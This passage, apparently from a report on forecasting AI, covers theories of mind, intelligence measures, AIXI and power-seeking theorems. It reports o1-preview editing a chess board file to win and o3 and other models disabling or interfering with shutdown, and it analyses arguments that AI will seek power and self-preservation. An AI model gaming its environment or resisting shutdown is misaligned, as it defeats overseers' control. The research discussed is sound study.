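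A common defence is that beliefs and desires are defined by what they do, so it doesn't matter what the brain is made of. Churchland replies that alchemists could have saved their theory in the same way. They explained metals by spirits such as "mercury", which they thought made things shiny and easy to melt. If an alchemist had redefined "having the spirit of mercury" as being shiny and easy to melt, no discovery about atoms could have refuted him.

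The parallel with alchemy shows that the defence of folk psychology is too easy, but it doesn't show that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy. Most of the failures on Churchland's list concern the mind's inner workings. He accepts that ordinary people predict each other's behaviour remarkably well, and claims only that we should take seriously the possibility that folk psychology is false. A forecaster who does so should not assume that an AI contains a part that stores a goal just because it behaves as if it had one.

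Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends folk psychology as a method of prediction. You can predict what an alarm clock will do from the laws of physics, or more easily from what its designer meant it to do. With a chess program, even the design may be too complicated to use for prediction, so you treat the program as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its position and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. If only three of 30 legal moves make sense for a player who wants to win, you can rule out the other 27 without knowing whether the program searches through positions or runs a neural network.

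Predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it seems well suited to designs that nobody has built, though it also seems to apply to anything at all. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We can correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the desire to fit. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts a great deal that we could not easily have predicted otherwise.

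*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this idea more exact. Suppose a picture has 900 black or white dots that form stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes takes a few dozen bits, and identifying each wrong dot takes about ten more, because ten bits can number 1,024 positions. The second description therefore needs well under 200 bits. On this account, a pattern is real if describing it and its exceptions takes less space than listing all the data. Similarly, a goal is a real pattern in a machine's behaviour if "it wants to win", with a short list of exceptions, can replace a long list of moves.

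Even a real pattern can break down in new conditions. Dennett says that to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, you have to go back to physics, because its designer never planned for that. Forecasters mostly want to know what AI will do in conditions nobody has tested. Dennett's reply to Churchland justifies talking about an AI's goals, but it doesn't show when such talk will stop predicting what the AI does.

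### When a language model's goal is a good guide

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the half of folk psychology that concerns beliefs. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments had turned out. For each case they asked for 16 answers, some probabilities and some decisions. They then checked whether a single number z, the model's supposed degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

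One version of their method works like this. Suppose a model should order a kidney test if the probability of disease is above 1/3, because missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a needless test. If the model has no general leaning towards testing or against it, then

odds of ordering the test = (odds of disease, according to z ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

If z is 1/2, the odds of disease are 1 and the odds at the threshold are 1/2, so the ratio is 2. The number β measures how strongly the model's choices depend on its belief. The model orders the test with probability 2/3 when β = 1 and 8/9 when β = 3.

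The most capable models came close to acting on a sharp threshold. Their inferred beliefs ranked their other answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and often still predicted their answers when the researchers rephrased the decision as a bet or moved to another subject. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results support Dennett's approach for strong models on questions with two possible answers, but they aren't evidence about goals, because the instructions supplied the goal each time. The beliefs also shifted as a model reasoned, so two runs of the same model could end up with different beliefs.

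Attributing a goal to a system can also predict its behavior well. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer it ran on. In some games, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that stored the board position to give itself a winning position. This would have surprised someone who thought of the model as a chess player and expected legal moves, but not someone who attributed to it the goal of winning by any means available.

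The opposite happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. During a long conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. A person who said this and meant it would still want it the next morning. But the chatbot kept no memory of the conversation, so its supposed desire predicted the next few replies and not what it would say in a new conversation.

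*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that attributing mental states to language models is harder than attributing them to people or animals. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and a model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may see intentions in a computer because of their own habits of interpretation, regardless of what the system can do.

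Programmers can mislead themselves in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that G0034 understands. The test also works for a box marked "world model" or "values" in a diagram of a future AI. If the forecaster changes the label to "module 7", she has to look at what the module does to decide whether it makes the system safer.

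Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, explains why some mental words may not apply at all. Our words for mental states implicitly presuppose a certain architecture. If a flea can only react to triggers, its "awareness" is very different from that of a chimpanzee, which may be able to compare possible actions. Physics has one basic architecture of matter to discover, but there are many kinds of mind, and each needs its own set of concepts. Unlike Churchland, Sloman expects a good theory to refine our everyday concepts instead of replacing them. The Bing case fits his account, because "wanting" someone to leave his wife normally presupposes a memory that lasts beyond one conversation.

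### Symbols, and what Dreyfus thought rules would miss

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, claimed to know what all intelligent systems have in common. Their 1976 paper, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defines a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions and has processes that create, change and copy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process the machine can carry out. They hypothesized that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

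"Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the theory that all living things consist of cells, since both are short, general and open to refutation. They stressed that their hypothesis might be false.

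The claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence would be more useful to a forecaster than the claim that they are sufficient, because it would rule out every other kind of design. But neural networks make it hard to apply. They run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, so in one sense even the most unfamiliar network confirms the hypothesis. In that sense, a program that forecasts the weather would confirm it too. Newell and Simon were making a stronger, more specific claim about the architecture of intelligent machines. Neural networks represent information as patterns of activity, which don't look much like expressions that stay unchanged until some process edits them.

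The text that a language model writes looks more like what Newell and Simon had in mind. It consists of separate tokens in a definite order, stays available until the end of the run, and can include a program that the model then carries out. If AI can reach general intelligence only by reasoning in text or code, Newell and Simon will have been partly right, and designs with readable reasoning deserve more weight. If networks that reason in internal states do as well, the claim that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence will be false in any interesting sense. The claim that a symbol system is sufficient may well be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between designs, because nearly all of them would run on a computer.

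The two men had also predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. They were right that machines could do these things, but wrong by decades about when. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, and AI did not produce mathematics that researchers find interesting in its own right until the 2020s.

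The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism from 1965 onwards. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), the last edition of his book, argues that human skill doesn't consist of applying rules to facts. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule, and a beginner who follows rules drives badly. Rules also need further rules about when to apply them, and this has to stop somewhere. His main objection was that programs would never pick out what is relevant, because people rely on background common sense to do this, and nobody can write it down in full.

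One of the programs Dreyfus criticized answered questions about stories set in restaurants. He asked whether it would know if the waitress walked forwards or backwards, or if the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Nobody had thought to put this into the program. The largest attempt to write common sense down, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, began in 1984. It collected millions of hand-written statements but, as Dreyfus had expected, failed to give machines anything like a child's grasp of everyday life.

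Today's chatbots easily answer Hubert Dreyfus's questions about restaurants, though nobody wrote the answers down as rules for them. This fits his view that common sense doesn't depend on a list of rules, but it counts against his claim that a neural network would need a body, needs and emotions like ours to generalise as we do. The models may have got their sense of what matters from millions of writers who had bodies, but they didn't need bodies of their own. Dreyfus's record on computer chess is also mixed. He mocked a program that had lost to a ten-year-old, and in 1967 a better program beat him.

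Dreyfus's arguments were strongest against one method, writing explicit rules. They were much weaker as claims about what computers can do, because he couldn't examine methods that didn't exist yet.

### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years on

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes up several of these warnings in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes four mistaken assumptions that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon.

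Melanie Mitchell argues in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" that people assume success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as progress towards landing on the moon. The warning still applies to chess programs, which can only play chess. It applies less well to language models, because training a network to predict text produced one system that translates, programs and writes proofs. The same approach may not lead to general intelligence, but its results so far are much more general than the monkey comparison suggests.

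They also assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers did well at tests for adults and badly at what a one-year-old can do. Mitchell's warning has held up well here. AI systems were writing publishable mathematics when getting a robot arm to pick up objects in an unfamiliar laboratory was still worth a research paper. Even so, a task that is easy for people and hard for machines may not stay hard for long, as the puzzles in the next section show.

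Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint about names to tests. A system that does well on a "reading comprehension" test may not comprehend what it reads. Companies now sell "reasoning models" that "think" before they answer. The monitoring research described earlier suggests that the written reasoning often helps produce the answer but can leave out what led to it, so it would be unwise to trust the label or to dismiss it.

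The last fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or emotions. Language models have since done a great deal of intellectual work without either. This is strong evidence that programming and mathematics don't require a body or emotions, but much weaker evidence that physical skills don't, or that a machine without feelings could have stable goals.

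### Intelligence as learning a lot from a little

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different way to measure machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough data or enough hand-written knowledge, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had. His definition uses the mathematics of program length, but the main idea fits on one line:

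intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience))

Suppose two systems learn the same game equally well. In made-up units, the game has a difficulty of 6 and both systems start with prior knowledge of 2. If one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 28, they score 6/(2 + 1) = 2 and 6/(2 + 28) = 0.2. By this measure, the first is ten times as intelligent at this task, although a test of their final skill would show no difference.

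To put this into practice, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, shown before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only what psychologists think young children know, such as how to count a few things, that objects persist, and that some things move towards goals. If all solvers start with the same knowledge and see the same few examples, differences in score should reflect how efficiently they learn.

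Language models did very badly at first, with GPT-3 scoring 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 a test version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, then released two harder ones. ARC-AGI-2 has more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim.

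| Test | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Best AI model in the foundation's launch paper |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table, published with GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6, best model at launch |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, foundation's standard set-up |
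| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, with memory management designed by OpenAI |

The two ARC-AGI-2 figures come from different testers, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by the change of tester. On ARC-AGI-3, the figure comparable with the earlier ones is 62.7 per cent. This score depends on both how many games Astra finished and how many moves it needed compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

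These results refute the claim that systems built around language models can't solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. Many sceptics had taken the early scores as evidence for that claim. The narrower claim that making language models bigger would not be enough still stands, since GPT-4o was far larger than the models of 2019 and still failed. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length, which modified the existing approach rather than replacing it. A forecaster would have been wrong to conclude from the early failures that AI needed a new paradigm, or to expect success from size alone.

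Chollet's definition also still holds, because a high score shows that a system has a skill but not how efficiently it acquired that skill. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles before the test, on top of its enormous pre-training, and companies rarely publish the figures needed to measure that efficiency. Astra also doesn't store what it learns from a game in its weights, so it would have to work the game out again the next time unless another part of the system saved that information. The foundation has said that it isn't calling Astra AGI.

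The last two rows of the table are perhaps the most useful for forecasting designs. They show the same model on the same day, and the 37-point gap between them comes from the software around the model. An estimate of what a future system can do may be far too low if it is based on tests of the network alone.

### Scoring machines by a theory of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of intelligence tests. They choose ten broad abilities, such as reading and writing, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and weight them equally. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

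The separate scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can partly hide this by giving a model very long inputs, so that it rereads its notes each time instead of remembering. For a danger forecast, the missing memory matters much more than the total. A system with zero for memory and 10 points in every other area would get 90 per cent, the same as one with 9 points in every area, but only the second could learn about its overseers over several months without outside help.

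The theory itself may not carry over to machines. Psychologists identified the broad abilities by finding which test scores correlate across large numbers of people. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also do fairly well at puzzles, which is why a short test can predict so much about a person. These correlations reflect human brains, education and upbringing. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but unable to form a single new memory, a combination not found in any healthy adult.

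Abilities are correlated in machines too. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three broad factors accounted for most of the differences between them. Larger models tended to do better at reasoning. But all of these models were built in much the same way, and there is no reason to expect the same three factors in a brain emulation or a collective of agents. Hendrycks and colleagues test all ten abilities, so they don't need to infer memory from mathematics. However, they still use a few tests to represent each ability, which relies on correlations found in people. Mathematical theories of intelligence don't refer to human beings, so they avoid this problem, but they have others.

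### Experiments that rule out a simpler explanation

Psychologists have long had to study minds that can't explain themselves, such as those of babies and animals. Forecasters can most safely borrow psychologists' habit of asking what else could have produced a result, and then changing one thing to find out.

Researchers have used a classic test for children to study whether language models can track what other people believe. The child hears about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and is asked what someone who has seen only the label will think is inside. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could answer such questions. Tomer Ullman then changed the story to make the bag transparent. The GPT-3.5 model he tested still answered that the person would believe the label, even though the popcorn was visible. It seemed to be matching the story to a familiar one. Kosinski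 later published a stricter version, in which a model got credit for a task only if it also passed several controls with small changes of this kind. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of these tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

Controls can also show that a model is better than it looked. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) tested models on stories in which somebody makes a hurtful remark without knowing it. GPT-4 did badly when asked whether the speaker knew, but very well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. Apparently it could infer the answer but tended not to commit to one. A Llama model had seemed to beat people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it mostly defaulted to answering that the speaker didn't know.

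Claas Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, used the same approach in 2025 with puzzles like those in ARC. They asked models to write down the rule as well as fill in the grid. When o3 received the puzzles as text, it filled in about as many grids correctly as people did, but its rules relied on accidental features more often than theirs. Grid scores alone would not have shown this difference, and a rule based on an accidental feature may fail on the next puzzle.

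The method is most valuable for questions about goals, where folk psychology is tempting and unreliable. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In some runs, o3 disabled the shutdown program. It might have done so out of something like a wish to survive, or because it put its instruction to finish the problems first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind tested this by adding an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority. The resistance disappeared in the models they tried, including o3, which suggests that confusion about the instructions had caused it. Palisade later found other models that sometimes interfered even when told not to, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. Testers can make the same comparison with a system of any design if they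 can change its instructions and run it again.

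## Ideal agents and claims meant to hold for every design

Some researchers start from perfect rationality rather than human psychology. An *ideal agent* is a mathematical model of a perfectly rational decision-maker, without the limits of a real machine. If a claim holds for every system that resembles the ideal, a forecaster could use it without knowing which design developers will build.

### An agent that considers every possible world

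The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It deals with its surroundings in turns. On each turn it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Its only aim is to collect as much reward as possible before its life ends. AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate:

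1. It discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length, so simple worlds count for more.
3. It works out how much reward each possible action would lead to in each of these worlds, assuming that it also chooses well on later turns.
4. It takes the action with the highest weighted average.

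Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes all this on one line. Without the labels that show what each sum covers, the line is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Here q stands for a program, ℓ(q) for its length in bits, and 2^−ℓ(q) for its weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present turn, k, to the last one, m. Each Σ before the bracket averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" picks the best action. The result, aₖ, is the action to take now.

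Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience. In a 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In a 12-bit program, the right button gives a reward of 3 and the left button gives nothing. The programs' weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI presses the left button because its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, compared with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right. The result rules out one of the programs, so AIXI can choose the better button from then on.

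AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because an action's expected value already includes the later rewards from any useful information it brings. Logic isn't part of the formula either, though Hutter hopes to show that AIXI would learn to reason logically because this helps it collect reward.

### A ceiling on machine intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the same idea into a measure. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment includes a rule for handing out rewards, so chess is one environment and a maze is another. An agent π has the score

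Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more here too.

Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low score because chess is only one environment and it can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. A better agent also has to plan. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, although climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much reward over two turns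 as resting.

AIXI has the highest possible score, but it doesn't win in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player would say yes again, but the 13th yes gets the player shot, while a foolish player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

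Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use this theory to limit forecasters' uncertainty. Extrapolating from current systems and trends gives information from below, though superintelligence may turn out very different. AIXI gives a bound from above, since no agent of any design can have a higher score. Human-level AI and superintelligence lie in between. AIXI is a way of learning, whereas a finished language model has already learned, so a fair comparison sets AIXI against an architecture and its training method, or gives AIXI the same training data. A specialised network might still beat AIXI on a few benchmarks, but AIXI is bound to win eventually as the range of tasks widens.

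The bound is real but hard to use. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. But engineers can calculate thermodynamic limits. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine manages 40 per cent knows how much room is left. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a language model's, so the theory can't show how far today's systems are from the bound or whether the systems of 2040 will be near it.

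Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI. One, published in 2011, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues accept that the theory has not been the main source of progress in modern AI.

### What the ideal agent leaves out

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that fits the data requires knowing which of the shorter programs ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. A computer could produce better and better approximations of AIXI's choice, but we could never know when it had reached the right one.

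AIXI is also modeled as separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to a man playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and whose brain nothing in the game can change. A robot, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it is made of parts that people can alter or switch off. AIXI can't represent its own reasoning as something that happens inside a machine that can be switched off, so it is a poor model for studying how a system would respond to being shut down.

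An agent that does reason about itself can fail at even a simple choice. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note, wants only money, and has worked out that it will take the $5. The usual formula for what it would get by taking the $10 divides one probability by another, but both are zero, so the answer is undefined. Logical implication doesn't help either, because a false statement implies anything. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. They show that, given enough time, it will prove this sentence and take the $5 because of it.

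Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Reflective oracles* are hypothetical devices that let an agent like AIXI reason about worlds containing other agents like itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that it still doesn't treat itself as part of that environment, and offers a framework meant for agents that do.

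Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct repair, having the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They proved that this version can fail to learn a world that just repeats each action back to it. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would pick such actions itself. They think highly of the version with reflective oracles, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

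AIXI's choices also depend on the *reference machine*, the basic computer used to measure program length. In the example with the buttons, suppose that on another machine the second program takes 11 bits, one fewer than before, and the first still takes 10. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The right button is now worth 1 and the left one 0.67, so AIXI presses the right one instead.

For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They construct a machine that makes AIXI almost certain of the dogma that it will get no reward for the rest of its life if it ever departs from a given set of rules. They can adjust the strength of this belief. When AIXI is about 99 per cent sure of the dogma,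 it expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from disobeying, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It never discovers its mistake, because the dogma correctly predicts what happens to an agent that obeys.

The rules can be any that a computer could follow, including foolish ones, so the Legg–Hutter score depends on the machine too. With a suitable machine, nearly any program can come close to the top score, and AIXI as defined on another machine can come close to the bottom. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that attempts to define "natural" machines, so that only those are used, just move the choice to another machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's practice of giving simpler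 environments more weight.

AIXI therefore depends on design more than it appears to. Its formula has no terms for neurons or layers, but someone still has to choose which hypotheses count as simple, and that choice has the same role as training data and architecture in a real system.

### Why almost any goal might lead to the same plans

The claim that forecasters most often apply to every advanced AI is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable system would have such "drives" unless its builders counteracted them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several, including staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources, all of which would help with almost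 any goal.

The argument doesn't mention architecture, but it does have premises:

1. The system has lasting goals, which concern the state of the world and continue beyond the task in hand.
2. It can foresee how its actions affect those goals, and it chooses actions for that reason.
3. It has some way to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and doing so is worth the cost and the risk.
4. It has no other aim, such as obeying its operators, that outweighs the benefit.

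The argument depends most on the premise about lasting goals, because that premise excludes the limited services described earlier, which stop when each job is done. Planning alone isn't enough to satisfy the premise. A chess program plans far ahead, but its goal concerns only the position on the board, and no chess move can stop someone from unplugging the computer.

Whether the last premise holds depends on what developers manage to teach. An AI that wants to cure malaria has a reason to avoid shutdown, but if it cares more about stopping when told, it has a stronger reason to accept shutdown. Bostrom's supporters reply that such a preference is hard to teach and may not last when circumstances change. They may be right, but this is a claim about training that instrumental convergence doesn't establish by itself.

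### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a *Markov decision process*, a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

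Here is an example simpler than theirs. An agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle in room A or room B. It cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the place where it ends up matters. Suppose the three places have rewards of 5, 1 and 0, in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
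| 5 | 1 | 0 | Left, shut down |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Left, shut down |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Right, stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Right, stay on |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Right, stay on |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | Right, stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. The same reasoning works for any three different numbers. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with either room A's or room B's makes staying on best. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case out of 1,001.

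Turner and colleagues proved this for much larger environments with certain symmetries. For "most" reward functions in this sense, it is optimal to keep options open and, if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, to avoid a final state such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

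They also define *power* as roughly the average reward an agent could obtain if its goal were picked at random. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while one that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two such random numbers.

The theorem supports the premise about lasting goals. If the agent cares only about its next reward, going right no longer has an advantage, because the agent is comparing one state on the left with one on the right.

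Several assumptions limit what a forecaster can infer. The agent must see the complete state of its world, the world must have finitely many states, and the agent's policy must be perfect, which real systems' policies rarely are. The result requires a symmetry that some environments lack, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. The result also depends on how one describes the world. Suppose the agent in the example could finish any one of three jobs before it shut down, and its reward depended on which job it finished. There would then be three shutdown states and two rooms, and shutdown would be best in three cases out of five.

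"Most" here means most arrangements of the rewards, with each arrangement counted equally, which again relies on the principle of indifference. Developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that these results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

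An agent can also be biased towards a plan that it is still unlikely to choose. Suppose it has 100 possible plans, and seizing a data centre is five times as likely as each of the other 99. The probability that it seizes the data centre is then 5/104, or a little under 5 per cent. Gallow's results show that rationality alone implies little about whether an agent will seek power. A particular system could still be likely to do so, since a developer may well give it a goal that calls for resources.

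### Turner's second thoughts

Alexander Turner, the theorems' first author, has since become one of their critics. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from an advanced AI. His sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. Its argument depends instead on agents being *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, redirects them to different outcomes.

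The three-state example shows why this is enough. An agent that always seeks the lowest reward, instead of the highest, also stays on in four of the six cases, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only two. A post on TurnTrout, Turner's blog, extends the result to agents that accept any good enough plan, and even to agents that pick the plan whose value is closest to a random number. The result doesn't apply to a machine that shuts down whatever its rewards are, because changing the rewards doesn't change what it does.

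In a later post on TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for AI safety work. He writes that his first paper mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent wants. In a memo on the same site, he explains that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each update changes the network. A network trained this way may come to want something else, or nothing in particular. He describes both of his papers in the memo as "irrelevant counting arguments" and says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems.

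Turner's self-criticism leaves the theorems true but makes them relevant to fewer systems. He still thinks the sequel is informative about the default incentives of systems that make decisions based on their consequences. In the memo, he rejects the idea that pre-training and light post-training alone would produce a schemer. He also lists what still worries him, starting with people who turn models into agents and set them to work on large projects. Such agents are the systems most likely to satisfy the premises of instrumental convergence.

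### What selection favours

In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth proposed another way to reach general conclusions, which he called *selection theorems*. A selection theorem shows what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, a market or the training of a network. Wentworth wants these theorems to describe the agent's internal structure, such as whether it has separate parts for beliefs and goals, and how those parts correspond to the physical system.

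A result about gambling, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956, illustrates this kind of claim. Suppose many gamblers bet repeatedly on the same coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a winning bet doubles the stake. After 100 throws with 60 heads, someone who always stakes a fifth of her money on heads has turned $100 into about $750. Someone who always stakes half has about $3 left. In the long run nearly all the money ends up with the gamblers who stake a fifth, whether they are mathematicians who calculated that fraction, simple programs that always use it or people who chose it out of superstition.

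We can reach this conclusion without knowing how the gamblers are designed, but we do have to know the rules of the contest. If the game ended after a single throw, a gambler who staked everything would be the most likely to finish richest. The result also describes only behaviour. The superstitious gambler doesn't represent probabilities, so selection for good betting doesn't guarantee the internal structure that Wentworth hopes to predict.

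Some well-known arguments for expecting goal-directed AI draw too strong a conclusion from selection against wasteful behaviour. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, having lost money. Selection should remove such agents, and the arguments conclude that the survivors should act as if they were maximising a single quantity. Wentworth showed in 2019 that this doesn't follow. A committee that accepts a trade only if no member objects also avoids losing money in a cycle of trades, yet it may have no single goal. If one member prefers A and another prefers B, the committee keeps whichever it already has. Selection against wasteful behaviour is therefore compatible with designs very unlike AIXI.

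### How general a claim really is

Claims that seem to apply to all AI systems differ in what a forecaster must know before she can use them.

| Scope of the claim | Example | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| True of all designs | No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish | Whether the limit affects the abilities she is worried about |
| True of designs with a stated property | A planner with lasting goals has some reason to avoid shutdown | Whether the leading systems will have the property |
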